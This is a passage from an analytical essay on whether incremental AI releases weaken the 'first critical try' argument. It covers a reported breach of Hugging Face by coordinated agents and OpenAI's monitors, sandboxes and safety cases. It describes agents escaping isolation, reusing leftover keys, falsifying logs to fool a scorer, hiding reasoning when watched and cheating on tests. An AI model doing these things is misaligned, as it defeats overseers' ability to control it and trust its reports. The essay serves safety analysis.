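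Stopping one group of agents was not enough to undo what they had done. Agents running on a different model found access keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain control of the service OpenAI had been trying to secure.

Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its monitors use, so the two findings may concern different records. The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, which they wrongly assumed would check how they got their answers, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers.

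The agents were aiming for a passing score, a much smaller aim than lasting power, and had no obvious reason to resist being switched off after the test. But they showed that systems can work together, escape isolation and tamper with evidence without any grand ambition. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) gives his estimate of the possible damage as hundreds of billions of dollars. This forecast comes from the head of a competing company, and even damage on that scale could be survivable. Still, an attack that nobody could switch off would be much closer to an irrecoverable error than anything on record.

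One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the breach was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". The record cannot show whether that is right, because it contains only errors that people were still able to record afterward. The absence of an irrecoverable error is therefore weak evidence about how likely such an error is. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the safety argument for the New York collider for the same reason.

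### Whether the repairs reach the cause

OpenAI now uses automated monitors that read its agents' written reasoning, and has staff on call at all hours. It says these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. In tests after the breach, the instructions and controls used in its products made agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for. It also wasn't using those instructions and controls during the breach, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

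OpenAI is also training models to avoid the behaviour that its monitors look for. This could favour models whose bad behaviour the monitors miss, a risk described in *Putting up Bumpers*. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the model responsible for most of the attack and of others derived from it. But it still needs to find out which parts of its training produced the behaviour, or the next model may learn it too.

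The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine, among other questions, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned repairs would reliably address the causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's planned repairs.

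In November, OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will look for signs of sabotage, including attempts by models to hide what they are doing. It can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property.

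## Whether step-by-step release weakens the argument or moves it

People have survived four years of language-model releases and a summer of serious accidents. Some conclude that the first-critical-try argument is now much weaker, because developers found faults early and corrected them. Others reply that the argument was never about these systems and that the critical try is still to come, probably somewhere other than a public release.

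### The case that the argument is weaker

Developers have spent years correcting general-purpose AI systems too weak to disempower anybody, so the first system strong enough to do so may be only one more step in a long series. The first-critical-try argument was most persuasive when people imagined that the first general-purpose AI would arrive suddenly and at full strength.

Some of the dangerous faults have also appeared early. Models broke rules in secret, cheated on tests and attacked other companies' computers while people could still stop them. Sam Marks had expected a period like this, in which AI systems deceive people before they are good at it.

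The systems that researchers can study are also becoming more relevant. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a strong reply to premise 2, because the relevant gap is between the critical system and the last ones people tested, not between the critical system and the first ChatGPT.

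Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice throw. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". He expects well-made AI systems to be among the best defences against badly made ones. Such defences could postpone the critical try.

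Some sceptics think the danger was never that unusual. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal after the Hugging Face breach, argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that useful measures are more readily available. If the breach was mainly a failure of ordinary computer security, decades of experience in that field should apply to AI. The two writers say they have no expert knowledge of AI, and they draw mostly on their work on environmental fears. That experience is a good reason to ask for the exact steps by which an AI system would cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that those steps would be familiar.

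### The case that the critical try has moved

As far as anyone can tell, every release so far has been non-critical, so the lessons come from systems that had little to gain by betraying their developers. Even extensive experience with a weaker machine can leave out what matters for a stronger one. For example, Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, about seventy years before the first steam-powered vehicle. Engineers learned a great deal about steam in between, but they learned nothing about brakes from pumps, which are stationary.

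It may also be getting harder to learn from each new model. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that about half the time, OpenAI's Astra could detect that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. By her account, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. OpenAI itself says monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

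A schemer that recognised only half the tests would soon get caught if it misbehaved whenever it failed to recognise one. But a cautious schemer would behave well whenever it thought a test was possible, so the share of tests it recognised would hardly matter.

Newer models therefore resemble the critical system more closely, while people can see less of what those models are like. Amodei's gold mine is worth a lot if the resemblance grows faster than the visibility shrinks, but nobody has a good measure of either.

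Christiano defended learning from weak systems in 2022 but has since become more worried. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a set of lectures from November, Christiano (2026) argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes.

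He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. His 2022 estimate was closer to 20%, but it didn't assume maximum speed, so comparing the two doesn't show how much his view has changed. He still thinks preparation can help, and he wants developers to slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to stop later when it matters.

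Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that good practice and moderate caution will be enough for much stronger ones. They disagree about whether success with current systems will carry over, and surviving more releases like today's will not settle that.

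### Evidence that would separate the two cases

Surviving a release that could not have been fatal is not evidence about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to much stronger ones. People were certain to survive it either way, so surviving many such releases is no more informative than surviving one. Survival does count against a prediction that those particular systems would kill everyone, but that prediction is about when systems become dangerous, and it could be wrong even if lessons don't carry over.

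A correct prediction across a jump in capability is better evidence. Before a developer trains a much stronger model, researchers could use the weaker ones to predict how it will behave. Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that such a prediction has a 0.9 probability of coming true if lessons carry over and 0.5 if they don't. By Bayes' rule, each correct prediction multiplies the odds that lessons carry over by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

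| Record | Odds multiplied by | Chance of transfer, starting from 50% | Chance of transfer, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of non-critical releases survived | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Five correct predictions | 19 | 95% | 83% |
| Five correct, one wrong | 3.8 | 79% | 49% |
| Five correct, two wrong | 0.76 | 43% | 16% |

With these numbers, it takes three correct predictions to offset one wrong one. Someone who starts out doubtful and sees five successes and one failure ends up almost exactly undecided.

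The calculation works only if researchers write the prediction down before they see the new model, and only if it concerns something a schemer would not fake. "The new model will behave well in our tests" is about equally likely to come true for a trustworthy model and for a skilled schemer, so its success shows very little. Predicting which tests the new model will fail, or how often it will recognise a test, would be more useful. Five predictions about the same model are also not five independent pieces of evidence, because one unusual feature of that model could make them all come true.

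Even a long run of successes would come from jumps between systems that could not take over. Moving to a system that could take over would also change what the system has to gain. So the table measures how well lessons carry over in general, and someone who believes AI systems can scheme skillfully could accept a figure of 95% and still expect the critical jump to be an exception.

### The record of predictions so far

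Developers can use smaller models to forecast fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text, which is usually measured by perplexity. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that the industry use perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

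However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures, and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. More importantly, perplexity doesn't measure what a model will do with its abilities, so a developer could forecast perplexity perfectly and still not know whether the next model will look for a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in.

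The record on behaviour is mixed. Experience with models that gave up at a barrier did not prepare OpenAI for a model that looked for a way round it. But Marks was right about early, clumsy deception, and Christiano's account of models that learn to cheat more cleverly gives some support to Karnofsky's warning about training against deception.

Marks and Karnofsky foresaw problems, which is encouraging, but foreseeing a problem doesn't show that its repair will carry over to the next model. These cases also can't go in the table, because nobody gave them a probability in advance, and anyone who picks examples afterwards can make the record look good or bad.

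OpenAI came close to a proper trial in August 2026. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it used smaller runs to assess the model's behaviour and gather evidence of alignment. A developer that published its forecast before such a run and the result afterwards would add one entry to the record. In an essay of 22 November, which Anews also reported, Pachocki asked developers to agree on which monitoring improvements they need before crossing each capability threshold. Such an agreement would commit them in advance, which has rarely happened so far.

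### From public release to training

OpenAI's rules show how the point of greatest concern has moved. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability. The framework tracks a risk only if it is, among other things, "instantaneous or irremediable", which is close to premise 1. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) dealt mainly with models already used outside the company, and with internal use only in some cases.

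The Hugging Face breach came two months later, during internal testing. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three successive stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

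A critical try during training is in one way worse than one at release. A company chooses when to release a finished model, but a model in training keeps changing and could gain a dangerous ability between two checks, without anyone having decided to take the risk. But during training the developer still controls all the computers the model runs on.

That control makes some kinds of proof possible. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment during research, so it depends heavily on sandboxes. It now trains its frontier models with no live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Whether a program can get from a sandbox to the internet depends on software, hardware and settings, which formal verification is well suited to checking. The proof would need to cover the settings as well as the sandbox's code. The September escape came through a configuration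 error, which a proof about the code alone would not have ruled out.

Even a perfectly sealed sandbox would not stop a model from influencing things outside it, because developers deliberately take out its outputs when they use it to write training data or score other models. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on the September guidelines, says that OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every such use of a misaligned model so that they can remove its effects. Developers eventually take the model itself out of the sandbox too. A proof of containment can therefore postpone the moment when people have to rely on a model's aims, but it can't remove that moment unless they never use the model for anything that matters.

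### From one system to many

About 700 agents worked together in the July attack, so the critical try may concern a group, as in the kind of decisive strategic advantage that Carlsmith attributes to coordination. Christiano argues that the breach followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that its agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim for complete control. He thinks an out-of-control group of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and could even succeed.

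Tests of single copies can miss this danger because a fault that is rare in one agent can become normal behaviour in a large group. If each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting up an unauthorised message board, a tester who runs one agent 300 times will probably not see it happen. But among 1,200 agents running at once, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, and the others may then join in.

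People could in principle prove that agents have no way to communicate. The proof would have to cover everything the agents share, because the agents in July used a service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose. A developer can make the proof easier by removing shared services, and Help Net Security reported that OpenAI had removed some that might be vulnerable. This kind of proof therefore looks difficult but realistic for agents in training.

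Isolation is much less realistic for agents at work, because companies want them to exchange messages with colleagues, customers and other agents. A specification would have to forbid harmful coordination while allowing ordinary cooperation, and nobody knows how to write one. Isolation also doesn't prevent agents from seeking power at the same time without any contact.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

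The critical try might also be the handover of AI research to AI. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation. He thinks that this, if left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In its share-offering document, quoted in thezvi's *AI #193*, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

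People still direct the work. OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

Handing research over to AI could be critical because it affects people's ability to correct mistakes. If people can no longer follow the research, a faulty generation of AI might design the tests for its successor and pass on its faults, and there would be no launch date to prepare for. Faster progress also leaves people less time to study each generation, so there could be fewer useful trials before the critical system even if capability keeps rising smoothly.

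OpenAI's leaders argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. A perfect proof that its goals are stable would not address this risk.

It is also hard to see what anyone could prove here. Friendly AI researchers wanted proofs for this process before any other part of AI development. It is now the part where people are furthest from having them, because the theorems required locating a system's goals in a way that nobody can with current models.

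Amodei instead proposes a waiting period, 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The wait gives people time to find a fault in a model before it is used to improve its successor, which adds a survivable trial that developers might otherwise skip.

The necessary wait depends on how long it takes to find faults. Fourteen days would have been too short to find either the Hugging Face breach, counting from its first signs, or the intrusions by Anthropic's models. Ninety days might have been enough only for the Hugging Face breach. Faster monitoring could shorten the necessary wait.

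In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, estimates how long such rules would delay the full automation of AI research. In the group's model, a 60-to-90-day wait delays it by a median of about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks, though he calls these figures highly uncertain. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years and would probably require an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter than that.

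The Swedish academic Olle Häggström wants to stop altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines somebody driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. He had first compared Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50 km/h, but changed this to 85 km/h after reading about the 14 days.

Slowing down helps such a driver only if it gives them time to see the edge. Amodei thinks slower AI development would give people that time, because he expects them to learn a lot from the models they already have. Häggström's conclusion follows if studying those models wouldn't reveal the danger, however slowly development went. They disagree about how much warning today's models give, which is the subject of premise 2.

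### Safety cases as a weaker demand

Even if nobody can prove that a system is safe, its developer may still have to argue that it is. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases, which come from safety-critical industries, as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, including to train, as well as to deploy. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic planned under its 2025 policy to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels.

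Requiring a safety case is a weaker form of demanding proof. Both require the developer to show that the system is safe before going ahead, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 rule about safe ground. But a safety case can rest on tests, expert judgement and monitoring, and it has to establish only that the risk is acceptable. It is also broader than most proofs, because it can cover what the staff will do when something goes wrong. A safety case could include a proof about a sandbox.

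OpenAI's September guidelines suggest what a case for a training run would contain. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, measure how often models recognise tests, and set a level of test recognition that would block the run. They should also keep records that agents can't alter. IT之家 adds that several senior managers would review the case and that each could veto the run. If nobody answered an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. All these managers work for the company that wants the model, so the vetoes work only if the managers are willing to use them.

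OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". This is a considerable concession, because the company answered the first-critical-try argument by saying that people can learn from each level how to make the next one safe.

The amount of evidence needed can also be large. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance a model is a schemer, and want to bring this down to 0.1% before they rely on it. They need evidence that is about 250 times as likely to appear if the model is trustworthy. Passing eight independent checks would be enough if each check caught half of all schemers and never flagged a trustworthy model. But independence is hard to achieve, because a schemer that can evade one check will probably be good at evading the others.

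Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades. He recommends that companies adopt rough practices early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. This is sensible for any run that people can survive, and better than waiting, but it means safety cases would improve by trial and error. A mistake in most safety cases would lead to a better case next time, while the case for the critical run has to be good enough the first time people rely on it.

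Lifland opposes using safety cases to set the pace of AI for now, and prefers limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He expects disputes over whether a model is safe enough to be unavoidable, given the state of risk assessment. Inspectors can enforce a limit on computing power by measuring it, without judging an argument. Such a limit gives people more time, but it doesn't show that any system is safe, so somebody would still have to judge that eventually.

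### What cheaper proofs change

Proofs became much easier to find in 2026. In October, OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of about three hours of computing per problem, according to thezvi's *AI #189*. In November, thezvi's *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. It also reported that Anthropic had then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million to 76,000 lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step.

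If these reports are right, one old objection to proof is now much weaker. In 2006 Yudkowsky could only hope for an AI system as inventive as a mathematician and as reliable as a proof checker. A model that writes proofs that a small program checks comes close to that.

The Riemann Hypothesis is also an unusually favourable case. Mathematicians have had a short, exact statement of it since 1859. Someone who trusts the checker can ignore the millions of lines of proof and read only the statement and the definitions behind it. A claim that an AI system will not disempower humanity has no agreed statement. Any such statement would have to include a description of the world, which might itself run to millions of lines that people would have to read.

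Faster proof-writing therefore helps most where people can already say exactly what they want. That includes much of the software used to contain AI systems, such as the code for sandboxes, networks and permanent records. ARIA's revised programme targets this kind of software. For groups of agents, AI could help prove that a training cluster has no hidden channels. Faster proof-writing changes little for the handover of research until somebody can state what a trustworthy successor is.

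The same mathematical ability could also undermine some proofs. Rabin's proof, for example, would offer no protection if factoring large numbers turned out to be easy. Before the details were clear, thezvi's *AI #197* reported that US security agencies had issued a statement in early December 2026 on recent advances in cryptography, and that eight large technology companies had joined the government in urging a rapid move to new encryption methods. If the security proof for a sandbox or a tamper-proof record assumes that a certain code is hard to break, the guarantee would be lost if an AI system learned to break that code, and others might find out before the developers did.
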